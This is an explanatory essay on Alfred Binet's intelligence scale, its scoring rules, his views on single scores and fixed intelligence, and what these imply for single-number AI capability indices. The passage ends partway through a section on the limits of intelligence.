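# Binet's warning about single intelligence scores and what it implies for single-number AI capability scores

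## What do a child's mental level and an AI system's headline score report?

Alfred Binet (1857–1911) was a French psychologist who, with the physician Théodore Simon, built the first widely used scale of children's intelligence. An examiner gives a child a series of short tests to find the child's mental level, which later writers call mental age. This is the age at which a typical child does as well on the tests as this child does. An eight-year-old may have a mental level of seven, or of ten. Binet published the scale in 1905 and revised it in 1908 and 1911, and he denied from the start that it was, properly speaking, a measure of intelligence. Later psychologists turned the mental level into the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly run a system through many tests, combine the results into one score, and rank systems by it. How far Binet's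 doubts apply to these scores depends first on what each kind of number represents.

### Why Paris schools wanted a test

An 1882 law made primary schooling compulsory in France for children aged six to thirteen, and by 1904 teachers were complaining publicly about pupils who could not follow ordinary lessons. That October, the Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission, which included Binet, to study how to educate these children. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, the English translation of their papers on the scale, Binet and Simon (1916) report that the commission barred schools from moving a child into a special class until an examination had shown that the state of his intelligence kept him from profiting normally from ordinary teaching. The commission did not decide what the examiner should ask or how he should compare the child with normal children, and Binet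 and Simon set out to supply both.

Existing practice gave Binet and Simon little to build on. Doctors sorted children with intellectual disabilities into three grades, *idiot*, *imbecile* and *débile*, but disagreed about what the grades meant. (The American editor had coined the word "moron" for the last of these; all of them were technical terms then.) Dr. Blin, a physician at the Vaucluse asylum, described a child who arrived with four certificates, the first calling him an imbecile, the second an idiot, the third feeble-minded and the fourth degenerate. Nobody could tell whether six years in a special class had helped a child, because an improvement on paper might only mean that the second doctor used milder words than the first. Mistakes could also harm a child, since a place in a special class, Binet and Simon wrote, "can never be a mark of distinction."

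The examiner also could not rely on the parents. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) expected families who wanted free board and lodging at an institution to exaggerate a child's weakness, and even to coach him to fake it. He expected families who wanted to keep a child in the ordinary school to insist that the child understood everything.

### From thirty tests to five for each age

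The 1905 scale consists of thirty tests in order of increasing difficulty. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match before the child's eyes to see whether they follow it. In the fourth, he offers a piece of chocolate and a cube of white wood of about the same size to see whether the child can tell which is food. In the eleventh, the child must repeat three digits. In the sixteenth, the child must explain how a fly differs from a butterfly, and in the twenty-second, put five identical-looking boxes in order of weight. In the thirtieth, the child must explain the difference between esteem and affection.

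An examination lasted at most twenty minutes, at about two minutes a test, and a practiced examiner could skip to the tests likely to be decisive. Binet wanted above all to catch failures of judgment. A complete answer earned a plus, a partial one a fraction, no solution a minus, and an absurd answer an exclamation mark. On this view, a child who hears 3, 0, 8 and confidently repeats 2, 3, 4 has made a worse mistake than forgetting a digit. The article gives no rule for adding up the marks. An examiner could see how far up the series a child got and compare him with ordinary children of his age, but the scale had no unit.

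In 1908 Binet and Simon made age the unit of measurement. They now had 58 tests, which they grouped under the ages from three to thirteen, with three to eight tests at each age. They placed a test at the age when most children began to pass it. In one test, the child had to explain what was silly about a statement, such as a man's saying that he would never kill himself on a Friday because Friday is unlucky. Almost no nine-year-olds, barely a quarter of ten-year-olds and half of eleven-year-olds could do it, so it became a test for age eleven. Repeating digits appears at several ages: two digits at age three, three at age four, five at age seven and seven at age twelve.

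Under the 1908 scoring rule, a child's level is first set at the highest age for which he passes every test, with one failure allowed. He then gains a year if he has passed at least five tests above that level, or two years if he has passed at least ten. Binet and Simon give the example of Jean, a nine-year-old who starts at level eight but also passes three tests for age nine and three for age ten. Those six passes earn him a year, which brings his level to nine, the same as his age.

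When Binet and Simon applied this rule to 203 schoolchildren, 103 came out at their own age, 44 ahead of it and 56 behind. Nearly all of those ahead or behind differed by a single year. Binet later explained that the fit was this close partly because in 1908 he had asked schools only for pupils who were in the right grade for their age. Two Paris school directors, Levistre and Morlé, tested pupils for the 1911 revision without selecting them this way and found some who were three or more years ahead or behind.

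In his 1911 revision, made without Simon, Binet responded to several complaints about the scale. He removed tests that mostly showed what a child had picked up at home, such as knowing his own age or the days of the week, and others that depended on schooling, such as reading and taking dictation. He also decided that the tests for ages eleven and twelve had been too hard, so he moved the age-twelve tests up to fifteen and made the hardest ones tests for adults. He moved the silly statements down from eleven to ten. Each level from age six upward now had exactly five tests, which allowed a simpler scoring rule. The examiner takes the age at which the child passes all the tests and adds one fifth of a year for every test passed beyond it.

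A mental level is an age-normed score, so its meaning depends on the people of known ages with whom the child is compared. Binet's 1911 table of how often children of each age passed each test is based on about twenty children per age, from two schools in the same part of Paris. When the director of a school in the city's richest quarter tried the scale on seven or eight of his own pupils, some were four and even five years ahead. Strictly, then, a mental level of seven means that a child did about as well as seven-year-olds from the kind of school where Binet's helpers worked.

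### Two children at 7.6

Binet illustrated the 1911 rule with an eight-year-old who passes all the tests for age six, then two of the five for age seven, three for eight, two for nine and one for ten. Each of the 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8 extra passes adds a fifth of a year, so the child's level is 6 + 1.6 = 7.6. Binet added that the fraction did not deserve full confidence, because it shifted from one examination to the next. The level also depends on the rule, since the 1908 method would have added one year for the same eight passes and put the child at seven.

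Binet did not say which tests this child passed. Suppose the child passed those in the middle column below, and a second eight-year-old, who also passed every test for age six, passed those in the right column. The tests come from Binet's 1911 list, but the second child and the choice of tests are invented.

| Tests for age | First child passes | Second child passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | describing a picture; naming four colors | showing the right hand and left ear; carrying out three orders given at once; counting a mixture of single and double sous |
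| 8 | comparing two objects from memory; spotting what is missing from a drawing; giving the date | counting from 20 down to 0; repeating five digits |
| 9 | defining words by more than their use; answering easy questions about what one should do | giving change from 20 sous; recognizing nine different coins |
| 10 | criticizing absurd statements | putting five weights in order |

The second child has also passed eight tests beyond age six, and so also has a level of 7.6. But the two children passed none of the same tests above the six-year level. The first can describe and define things and spot nonsense, but cannot make change. The second handles numbers and coins well and follows instructions, but cannot say what is wrong with a foolish sentence. A teacher planning their lessons would want to know this, but could not learn it from the score of 7.6.

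There are 125,970 ways to pass exactly eight of the twenty tests for ages seven to ten, and the rule gives all of them the same level. A third child who passed all five tests for age seven, three for age eight and no others would also be at 7.6. Most of the possible combinations would never occur in practice, since a child who passes the hard tests usually passes the easy ones as well. But uneven records were common enough among real children. Binet and Simon found that their nine-year-olds all passed the easy tests and all failed the very difficult ones, while on those in between "some pass one, some another."

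### How the level became a quotient

Neither a child's mental level nor the gap in years between that level and the child's age shows how unusual the child is. A child of five with a mental level of four and a child of ten with a mental level of nine are each a year behind, but that year is a fifth of the younger child's age and a tenth of the older child's. In *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*, finished in 1912 and published in English in 1914, the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing the mental age by the child's actual age. He later explained in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* that the quotient was to supplement Binet's measure. The mental age gave a child's present status, and the quotient was meant to express "a kind of intellectual constant" that would hold while performance rose with age.

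In 1916 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, built the quotient into an American revision of Binet's scale and expressed it as a percentage. Binet's eight-year-old, at a level of 7.6, would have an IQ of 7.6 ÷ 8 × 100 = 95. Using results from about a thousand schoolchildren, Terman moved tests between ages and changed the standard for passing them until the median child in each age group scored close to 100. Because the quotient divides mental level by age, it can stay the same while a child learns a great deal. A child with a level of four at age five and eight at age ten has an IQ of 80 both times, although his level has doubled.

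Psychologists have since kept the name IQ but stopped dividing mental level by age, a calculation that makes little sense for adults because it is unclear what the mental level of a forty-year-old would be. An IQ is still age-normed, as Binet's measure was, but it now gives a person's rank among people of the same age rather than a mental age. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. Someone who scores 115 is one standard deviation above the mean and scores higher than about 84 percent of people the same age.

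### The headline scores of AI systems

Evaluators compare AI systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a system's score is the share it solves. One benchmark covers one kind of work, so several organizations combine results from many benchmarks into a single number, called a headline score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calculates by fitting a statistical model to the results of many systems on many benchmarks. The alternative is a profile, which gives a separate score for each ability or kind of task, such as mathematics, programming, or understanding images. For the two eight-year-olds, the table is a rough profile and 7.6 is the headline score.

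A child's mental level is defined by what is typical at each age, whereas a system's value on Epoch's index depends on how it did compared with other AI systems and on how hard those systems found the tasks. A parent who hears "7.6" can picture a child of seven and a half, but someone who hears an index value has to know what other systems scored, and even then may have little idea of what the system in question can do.

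A child's mental level and an AI system's headline score each reduce many results to one number, and Binet's work raises two questions about both. The first is whether one number can stand for ability, since two children, or two AI systems, may earn the same number by succeeding at different things. The second is whether a score reflects something fixed in the child or system, or only how it performed on those tasks on that occasion. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. Children's abilities might rise and fall together, so that one number summarizes them well, and still improve a great deal with teaching. Or each ability might hold steady for years even though no single number could summarize them all well.

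## Did Binet hold that intelligence cannot be put into one number?

Binet's papers on the scale support a narrower claim than the view he is known for, which is that intelligence is too broad for any single number. In 1905 he wrote that the scale could rank children by intelligence but could not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length, and in 1908 he and Simon added that a child's result reflects both intelligence and what the child has learned. But he also set out to find each child's overall level, and in 1911 he gave a general argument for pooling many tests into one result.

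### Ranking children and measuring them

Right after introducing the scale in his 1905 article, Binet wrote that it did not, properly speaking, measure intelligence, "because intellectual qualities are not superposable" and nobody can measure them the way one measures a line. Instead, the scale gave "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences." In the same sentence, he conceded that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure."

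To superpose two sticks is to lay one on the other and see whether their ends meet. If they do, the sticks are equally long, and a carpenter can measure a table by laying equal sticks end to end along it and counting them. Each stick adds the same length wherever it lies in the row, so lengths can be added, subtracted and compared as ratios. Two meters and three meters make five, the step from two to three is as long as the step from nine to ten, and six meters is twice three. An examiner has no similar way to check whether repeating five digits takes as much intelligence as criticizing a foolish sentence.

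Ranking requires much less, because the examiner only has to decide which of two children did better. That is enough to find the middle child in a class or count how many children stand above a given child, but not to compare averages. Suppose that one school has two pupils at levels 6 and 10, and another has two at 7 and 8. The averages are 8 and 7.5, so the first school seems to be ahead. But if the levels are only ranks, any other numbers in the same order will do as well. If the four levels are renumbered 6, 8, 9 and 10, every child keeps the same rank, but the averages become 8 and 8.5, which puts the second school ahead.

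Mental levels are given in years, but a year need not represent the same gain in intelligence between nine and ten as between five and six. Binet and Simon faced this problem in 1908, when they found only small differences between their nine-year-olds and their ten-year-olds. They asked whether the tests were at fault and answered, "We do not know." Binet still did arithmetic with the levels, and in 1911 he calculated that 30 pupils from a well-off Paris school were on average about three quarters of a year ahead of 30 from a poor one. That figure makes sense as a comparison with the usual progress of schoolchildren, but it does not correspond to a fixed amount of intelligence.

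Binet distinguished classifying from measuring before he had a scale. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, finds the distinction in an 1898 paper and suggests that it came from the French mathematician Jules Tannery. In 1875 Tannery had attacked the German scientist Gustav Fechner's claim that he could measure the strength of sensations. Tannery objected that a sensation of heat changes in kind as it grows stronger, since at some point it begins to hurt, and so it does not grow by a constant unit. Michell admits that he has no direct evidence that Binet was thinking of Tannery, but he reads Binet's phrase "diverse intelligences" in the same way. On this reading, a child higher on the scale can do different kinds of things from the child below him, and does not simply have more of the same ability. Michell calls such a series a heterogeneous order and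 offers prison security as a possible example. One prison might be more secure than another because of its walls, and a third more secure still because of its guards, so it would make little sense to ask whether the two differences in security are equal.

Michell goes further than Binet and concludes that mental abilities in general are not quantities, because each harder problem in, say, a mathematics test requires different knowledge and skills from the one before. But differences in kind don't rule out a single underlying quantity. In one of Michell's own examples, ice, water and steam differ in kind, yet temperature is a single quantity across all three. Success on very different problems might also depend on a single quantity. Michell answers that psychologists who believe in such a quantity have to show that it exists, and that they merely presume it in their statistical models.

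Whoever is right, a hierarchy is a single order, so one number can record a child's place in it even if the steps are uneven. People who think intelligence is too broad for one number object instead that children fall into one order for memory, another for judgment and another for language, and that nobody can merge these orders fairly. Binet may have hinted at this with the words "diverse intelligences," but he went straight on to write that the scale would show whether one person "rises above the other and to how many degrees."

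### What goes into a child's result

In 1905 Binet wanted the examiner to treat every child as "a complete ignoramus," unable to read or write, and he believed his tests took no account of what the child had learned. By 1908 he had given up this belief. Binet and Simon found that which tests children passed earlier than expected depended on how children come by the answers.

Naming the days of the week was then a test for age nine, for instance, but many six-year-olds at a nursery school could do it because a parent or teacher had taught them. Children also often passed tests ahead of their age when the tests needed neither schooling nor special words, such as putting weights in order or interpreting a picture. They were not early in counting backward from 20, which they learned at school at a set time. No child was early in answering the harder questions about what to do in a given situation,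 because these contained expressions such as *prendre parti* (to come to a decision), which children pick up slowly.

Binet and Simon concluded that a child's result depends on "intelligence pure and simple," knowledge picked up outside school, knowledge taught in school at a fixed age, and command of language, which comes partly from school and partly from the family. They wrote, "It is something far more complex that we measure." *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* (2022) similarly concludes that some of the original scale's tests draw on processes such as judgment and memory, and others on content such as the names of objects.

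Binet and Simon did not estimate how much each of the four contributes, and two children may reach the same level through different mixtures of them. They thought an examiner could deal with this by looking at the separate tests. A bright child who had spent his school years herding sheep would do badly at reading but could show his intelligence by repeating digits, arranging weights and interpreting pictures. When examining such a child, they advised, the examiner should pass lightly over the tests that resemble schoolwork. To follow this advice, an examiner needs the record of passes and failures as well as the level.

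Children often passed the weight-arranging test before the expected age, but it was also the one test they often failed well after that age. Binet and Simon concluded that the skill "constitutes a faculty independent of the whole," yet they kept the test in the scale.

### Intelligence and success at school

Binet and Simon also distinguished intelligence from the ability to learn at school, which takes attention, will, regular habits and sustained effort. They tested 14 pupils who were three years behind in their studies. The pupils' mental levels were one to five years behind their ages, with four pupils only one year behind. For those four at least, a low mental level could hardly explain the whole delay at school.

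A short examination cannot reveal a lack of attention or effort, because the examiner's presence makes up for it. Teachers had told Binet and Simon that the pupils of one special class could barely pay attention. Yet when these pupils had to cross out certain letters in a printed text with an experimenter beside them, they crossed out as many as ordinary pupils did. Binet and Simon wrote that when the experimenter sits with an inattentive child, the letters the child crosses out "represent your action combined with his." Binet and his colleague Vaney then gave the task to 17 pupils, first with an experimenter present and then unsupervised among their classmates. Some pupils kept up their pace without supervision, while others crossed out far fewer letters. Binet and Vaney took a drop as the sign of an inattentive child, and their verdict matched the teacher's for 14 of the 17.

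Binet and Simon expected qualities such as attention and will to matter after school too, since they thought life less "a conflict of intelligences" than "a combat of characters." This seriously limits what anyone should predict from a mental level. But because they counted these qualities as separate from intelligence, it doesn't show that intelligence itself is too varied for one number.

### Mature answers that make no sense

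Binet and Simon separated the *maturity* of intelligence, which is its growth with age, from its *rectitude*, which is its soundness. One twelve-year-old pupil had maturity without rectitude. He fit three given words into a single sentence, which younger children cannot do, but the sentence was meaningless.

Binet and Simon give a clearer case in *La mesure du développement de l'intelligence chez les jeunes enfants* (1911), a brochure on how to apply the scale. The examiner shows a picture of a man and a boy pulling a cart and asks what is there. Three-year-olds list the things they see, seven-year-olds describe what the people are doing, and older children interpret the scene, for instance as poor people moving house. An adult whom Binet and Simon knew to be foolish said that the scene takes place in February. This answer ranks above a seven-year-old's description because it is an interpretation,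 but it also shows poor judgment, since nothing in the picture points to February rather than October or March. Binet and Simon wrote that this lack of judgment is independent of the ranking of the answers.

In 1908 Binet and Simon tried counting absurd answers. Thirteen pupils aged nine to twelve, whose mental levels were one to four years behind their ages, gave 43 absurd answers, or 3.3 each. Ten normal nine-year-olds gave four, or 0.4 each. Binet and Simon took this as a sign that the first group lacked soundness as well as maturity. The comparison is too weak to show this, because many of the thirteen may have had mental levels well below nine, and younger normal children at those levels might also give many absurd answers. Binet and Simon partly saw the problem, since they ended by asking whether a lack of soundness sometimes results from a lack of maturity.

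In 1905, Binet called judgment the fundamental faculty of intelligence and had examiners give absurd answers their own mark. Under the later scoring rules, a child who fails a test with an absurd answer loses no more than a child who stays silent, and an answer like the one about February can even raise the level. The final number therefore gives little weight to the kind of error Binet had thought most revealing.

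### The case for one overall level

Binet recognized in 1905 that a person can be strong in one ability and weak in another. He noted that some people with severe intellectual disabilities have a good musical memory or a gift for mechanical work. He was then observing a girl whose memory was far better than his own, though he considered her a classic case of imbecility. Helen Keller and Laura Bridgman were deaf and blind but very intelligent. Binet concluded that memory and the senses matter little compared with judgment, "otherwise called good sense," and that a person with good judgment can never be an imbecile, rather than treating these cases as a reason to describe each ability separately. He left special aptitudes for a later work and limited this one to measuring "general intelligence." He even imagined extending the scale to adults, to measure, "or try to measure, talent and genius."

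By 1908 Binet and Simon had largely dropped their caution about the word "measure." Their principal conclusion was that they now had an instrument "which allows us to measure the intellectual development of young children." They mocked doctors who published percentages of "slightly" and "profoundly" feeble-minded pupils without saying how they told the two apart. They compared this to reporting that 43 percent of Parisian men were tall and 42 percent short without defining either word. They wanted more numbers in the diagnosis of children, provided the numbers came from a stated procedure.

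Some readers have found this hard to reconcile with the denial of 1905. Michell cites a 1987 article by R. Nash that accuses Binet of "intellectual bad faith." Michell himself thinks that Binet was defying the philosopher Henri Bergson, who had argued against psychological measurement. Michell also blames Bergson for damaging Binet's hopes of a professorship. A simpler explanation is that Binet meant what he wrote about the necessities of practice. To decide whether a child needs a special class, a school has to know whether he falls far enough below others of his age, and it can learn that from a ranking. Michell grants that most practical decisions based on test scores use only the order of the people tested.

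Binet made his general case for pooling test results at the end of his 1911 paper, the last in Binet and Simon's collection. He complained that psychologists would give children one or two quick tests of a trait, look for correlations and find nothing. They might test a child's suggestibility with lines and then with weights, and the two results would hardly agree. He proposed combining all the tests of a trait and classifying pupils by the combined result. "One test signifies nothing," he wrote, but "five or six tests signify something." He added that one might almost say, "It matters very little what the tests are so ..."

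His argument rests on the role of luck in any single answer. Binet had noted in 1905 that a child may spoil a memory test because a fly lands, a door opens or a cock crows. Another child may pass a test because his mother happened to teach him the answer. Such accidents differ from one test to the next, so over many tests they tend to cancel out, while whatever the tests have in common adds up. If the accidents are independent and about equally large, the typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so averaging 25 tests cuts it to a fifth of the error in one.

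Psychologists also express this as reliability, the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than chance. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for it. If one test has reliability r, then k comparable tests together have a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If a two-minute test has a reliability of 0.2, for example, five such tests together reach 0.56 and thirty reach 0.88. So Binet could be right that an examiner learns almost nothing from one test but something from a handful.

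The formula assumes that the tests share something. Binet assumed this too, since he and Simon had grouped their tests "supposing that they all more or less tend in the same direction." He did not check this by correlating the tests, and he thought it was too early for psychologists to try. Pooling also does not supply the missing unit of measurement, and it removes only the errors that vary from test to test. A large vocabulary, for example, helps a child on many tests, so its effect builds up along with that of intelligence, and adding more tests of the same sort will not separate the two.

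Binet's evidence was a trial by a Mademoiselle Giroud, who gave schoolchildren some forty questions that a colleague, Ferrari, had written for patients. She judged only eight or ten of them fit for children, yet the number of good answers still rose quite regularly with age. Binet treated a rise with age as the mark of a good test. But vocabulary and general experience also grow with age, so a total could meet this standard without showing which of two eight-year-olds is more intelligent.

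*Binet's Error* (2017) takes this criticism much further. It argues that intelligence grows in childhood through mechanisms entirely different from those that make one person more intelligent than another, and that Binet was therefore wrong to treat the two as one thing. If so, a seven-year-old with a mental level of nine gets the same score as a typical nine-year-old, but for different reasons. Binet himself had seen part of this difficulty in 1905, when he warned against fully equating a fifteen-year-old who is making his first attempts at speech with a normal child of three.

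Binet also did not quite follow his own slogan about the choice of tests. In the 1911 brochure, he and Simon ranked the picture test above all others and wrote that they would not hesitate to choose it if they could keep only one.

### Where the stronger claim came from

Binet's early readers tended to make the opposite mistake. Michell reports that Lewis Terman, who later built the American revision, underlined the phrase about "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. In 1914 Margaret Drummond, who favored the tests, described Binet's ideal as a scale that would measure intelligence much as a foot-rule measures height, a comparison Binet had rejected.

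The idea that Binet thought intelligence too complex for a single number goes back at least to the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose book *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) attacked the ranking of people by IQ. Gould quoted Binet's sentence about superposable qualities. But Binet's reason in that sentence is that intellectual qualities cannot be measured as lengths are, which still allows children to be ranked in a single order. Later summaries that cite Robert Siegler's article *The Other Alfred Binet* (1992) add that Binet wanted psychologists to study the diversity of intelligence qualitatively rather than quantitatively. *The Psychologist* (2009), a British magazine, went further, saying that Binet "would have abhorred" putting a number on a child's mental ability. Binet gave children such numbers for years, eventually in fifths of a year, though he warned against trusting the fractions.

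These later writers had some evidence for their reading. Binet and Simon called the definition of intelligence a "problem of fearful complexity" and declined to offer a general theory of it. Huteau (2016), in *Alfred Binet et la psychologie de l'intelligence*, also points out that Binet always declared two aims. He wanted to know how people differ in a given mental function, which led him to the scale, and how the functions fit together within one person, which led him to describe intellectual types. He had studied his two daughters in this second way, and called Marguerite an "objectivist" and Alice a "subjectivist." He plainly thought there was more to a mind than its level. But when he explained in 1905 why the scale was not a true measure, he did not give these types as a reason, and in 1911 he was still urging psychologists to combine more tests into one result.

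## Did Binet think a score revealed a fixed, inborn level?

Binet did not think a score revealed a fixed, inborn level. He wrote that a mental level describes a child only at the time of the examination, that teaching can raise intelligence, and that fear, inattention or practice can shift a result within days or even minutes. Each claim could be true without the others, and he had better evidence that results shift than that teaching raises intelligence. But he also believed that his tests could assess a "natural intelligence" separate from what school had taught, and that everyone eventually meets a limit.

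### A diagnosis for the present moment

At the start of his 1905 article, Binet limited himself to the child's mental state at the time of the examination. He would not ask why the child was behind or try to separate acquired from congenital disability. He also declined to make a prognosis: "we leave unanswered the question of whether this retardation is curable." A school could decide where to place a child without knowing the cause or the prognosis, because it mainly needed to know whether he could follow ordinary lessons now.

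In 1908 Binet and Simon gave a reason for this reserve. Nobody had been able to measure the mental development of children with intellectual disabilities, so nobody knew how a child of a given age and mental level would turn out. They had just tied the old medical grades to mental levels, with *idiot* covering levels up to two years, *imbecile* two to seven, and *débile* starting at eight. A thirteen-year-old with a level of six therefore counted as an *imbecile*. But they warned that "these diagnoses apply only to the present moment." The child might move up a grade with age or stay in the same one for life.

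Because each grade is a range of mental levels, a child can move from one grade to the next while still developing slowly. A child with a mental level of six at age nine and eight at age twelve has moved from *imbecile* to *débile*, but his level is two thirds of his age both times. Binet and Simon wrote that they did not know whether such a child could catch up with others.

By 1909 Binet wanted examiners to look into causes as well. In *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* ("Modern Ideas about Children"), he wrote that a level is of interest only if the examiner also works out what produced it. The level does not show whether a child who is behind is going through a short or long pause in development, or seems dull because adenoids are blocking his nose.

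### Fear, ill will and practice

Some children knew more than they showed. Binet and Simon held up a string and asked a three-year-old whether it was string, and he shook his head. They then asked whether a cup, a button and a thimble were string, and he nodded each time. He almost certainly knew what string was, because he got every answer wrong. Binet and Simon thought that an examination generally makes children of this age seem less intelligent than they are.

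For this reason, the 1905 instructions had codes for four causes of failure: ignorance, resistance, timidity and distraction. Ignorance meant that the child did not know the word or thing in the question. Some Paris children, for example, had never seen a butterfly, so they could not explain how one differs from a fly. A sulking or frightened child might refuse to answer, and Binet told the examiner to go on to another test, offer a piece of candy or try again another day. If a child failed to repeat three digits because his attention had wandered, the examiner gave him another series and counted success on the second attempt as a pass.

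Under the 1911 instructions, examiners marked silence with a zero, to distinguish it from a wrong answer, and a doubtful result with a question mark. They also had to record in a notebook the child's important answers in full, his manner during the examination, the people present and anything unusual that happened. Binet wrote that a measurement consisting only of symbols "seems to me not to be trusted," because it encouraged carelessness and even fraud.

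Adults could lose their composure too. Binet tested about fifteen soldiers who were recovering at the Val-de-Grâce military hospital in Paris. Several turned pale, answered in trembling voices, and gave some of the most absurd answers. A few senior officers were watching, and Binet reports in *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* that the soldiers' answers generally improved after the officers left. He concluded that emotion had temporarily lowered the soldiers' intellectual level. He did not count the answers or vary the order, so some of the improvement may have come from the soldiers getting used to the questions.

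Binet and Vaney's letter-crossing experiment gives figures for the effect of an examiner's presence. Each pupil had two supervised sittings and one unsupervised, all of five minutes. The figures in Binet and Simon give these averages for the second supervised sitting and the unsupervised one:

| Teacher's judgment of the pupils | Letters crossed out beside the examiner | Letters crossed out unsupervised | Drop |
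|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive (8 pupils) | 148 | 113 | 23% |
| Inattentive (10 pupils) | 109 | 61 | 44% |

The printed table lists eighteen names, although Binet and Simon wrote of seventeen pupils. One pupil fell from 157 letters to 33. Boredom may have added to both drops, since the unsupervised sitting apparently came last.

Binet also wanted to know whether a child would get the same result twice. Jeanjean, a student at his laboratory, gave five pupils of about nine 22 or 23 tests each on April 26, 1910, and again on May 10. The second time, the pupils passed a total of 14 tests that they had failed before and failed two that they had passed. About one result in seven had changed, and every child had gained overall.

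The average gain was a little over two tests, which under the 1911 rule is about five months of mental level in two weeks. Binet thought the pupils had got used to the examination, and suspected that they had also compared notes. One pupil, who had taken the tests two years earlier, still remembered that the right change in the shopping test was 16 sous. Some of the largest gains came on the test of saying as many words as possible in three minutes, where one pupil went from 54 to 79. Binet thought the effect might be smaller after a year, and called a fresh set of tests "useful—but not indispensable." But anyone who wants to show that teaching has raised a child's level first has to rule out a gain from retaking the tests.

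### Richer and poorer schools

Two Belgian researchers, Ovide Decroly and Julia Degand, had given the tests to children from well-off families, who scored on average a year and a half ahead of Binet's Paris pupils. Binet asked Morlé, the school director who had helped him with the 1911 revision, to compare two Paris primary schools. One was Morlé's own, among the poorest in the city, and the other had pupils from comfortable homes. Morlé tested thirty pupils of matching ages from each, and avoided learning how well they were doing in class.

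| School | Ahead of age | At age | Behind age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 5 | 13 | 12 | about ¼ year behind |
| Better-off | 16 | 10 | 4 | about ½ year ahead |

Within Morlé's own school, though, Binet found no such pattern. Four of the ten poorest pupils were above average in intelligence, compared with four of the eighteen best-off. He suggested this was because the families at one school did not differ enough to matter and the children all had the same lessons.

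None of this shows how much of the gap was inborn. Binet thought that children of poorer families lagged slightly in height, strength, schoolwork and intelligence, and that some of these differences were probably acquired and others "probably congenital." He explained the details of the gap in test results mainly by the children's surroundings. The Belgian children were furthest ahead on tests that involved language, and he believed this was because they heard richer speech at home. He also thought that a child's intelligence develops better in a class of fifteen or twenty than in a large one. When a Paris directress named Thévenot found her pupils 1.7 years ahead on average, he pointed out that she taught only fifteen of them, in a prosperous part of the city. Because her pupils had both advantages, he could not tell how much each contributed.

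Binet was equally cautious when a teacher told him that intelligent parents have intelligent children. He replied that questions of heredity "are still but little known" and that children with intellectual disabilities often had normal brothers and sisters.

### The protest against "brutal pessimism"

Binet's best-known statement against fixed intelligence comes from *Les idées modernes sur les enfants*. He had often heard teachers say, in front of a weak pupil, that the child was not intelligent and would never amount to anything. When Binet himself called a Greek philosopher by the name of a La Bruyère character in his baccalaureate examination, the indignant examiner told him he would never have a philosophical mind. "Never! What a big word!" Binet wrote. He complained that some recent philosophers seemed to support such verdicts by claiming that a person's intelligence is a fixed quantity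 that nobody can increase. "We must protest and react against this brutal pessimism," he wrote, and he promised to show that it had no basis.

Binet first cited experiments on practice. Someone learning to type for an hour a day had gone from 300 words an hour to 1,100 in 56 days. In another experiment, 250 daily trials over two years had cut the time needed to cross out letters in a text from six minutes to three. The psychologist Bourdon had found that such gains could last through seven years without practice. Binet argued that intelligence consists of many small functions working together, such as observing, remembering and telling things apart, rather than one indivisible function. If practice improves each of these, he reasoned, it should improve the whole, and a person can become "literally more intelligent".

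Binet's conclusion follows only if practice on one task also helps with others. A typist who has more than tripled her speed may be no better at judging an argument. Binet admitted that the experiments made his conclusion only highly probable, but he thought the new special classes in Paris had made it certain.

The pupils in these classes had attended school regularly but were three years behind when they entered. A year later, Binet and his colleagues compared the pupils' new work with their old exercise books. The pupils made fewer mistakes in dictations of equal difficulty, read with more expression and solved arithmetic problems they couldn't solve before. A school director who visited every six months to make his own measurements agreed. To show the size of the improvement, Binet described a class that enters three years behind and is only two years behind a year later, having covered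 two years of schoolwork in one.

Each teacher had about fifteen pupils, gave them work they could manage and repeated any lesson a pupil had not understood. The teachers also used exercises that Binet called "mental orthopedics." These were supposed to strengthen attention, memory, judgment and will, as physical orthopedics straightens a crooked spine. The pupils had trouble listening or sitting still, so Binet thought they first had to learn how to learn.

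In the first exercise, the teacher gave a signal and the whole class had to stay as still as statues, at first for a few seconds and later for a full minute. The first attempt ended in giggling, but soon even the rowdiest children were competing to hold still the longest. Once a week they squeezed a dynamometer, which measures grip strength, and the teacher charted the class's progress on a large sheet on the wall. They carried bowls filled to the brim with water without spilling any, and made as many dots on paper as they could in ten seconds. To train their memory, they looked at nine objects on a board for five seconds, went back to their seats and wrote down what they had seen. In one class, two thirds of the pupils could name all nine. Some visiting members of parliament tried the exercise and did much worse than the children.

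Binet explained that the politicians had not had the children's intensive training. But his explanation is also a reason not to treat progress in these exercises as a gain in intelligence. Practice had made the children better than the politicians at remembering objects on a board, but nobody would conclude that the children were now more intelligent than the politicians.

He expected a similar objection to the gains in schoolwork, that he had shown how to teach ignorant children quickly, not how to make them more intelligent. He answered that these children had been more than ignorant, since weak attention or understanding had kept them from learning in ordinary classes, and that they were now learning. He granted that separating the share of intelligence from that of instruction would be extremely difficult, and perhaps useless, since a person's value to society depends on both. He claimed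 an increase in intelligence only in a "practical sense," meaning that the children had become better able to learn.

With this answer, Binet gave up the distinction he and Simon had drawn in 1908 between intelligence and the ability to learn at school. They had also proposed a direct way to settle such questions. When some doctors praised a thyroid treatment for children with intellectual disabilities, Binet and Simon replied that it would be simpler to measure the children's intelligence before and after treatment. For the special classes, Binet reported progress in spelling, reading and arithmetic, but did not report the pupils' mental levels before and after the classes. He also had no comparison group, and supposed that the pupils would have fallen further behind in ordinary classes. His results were a good reply to teachers who had given up on these children, but they do not show that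 the children's intelligence, as his scale was meant to measure it, had risen.

### Natural intelligence and its limits

Binet thought teaching could raise intelligence only up to a limit. Practice brings large gains at first and then smaller ones, until further effort achieves almost nothing. He called the existence of this limit incontestable and said it varies by person and by mental function.

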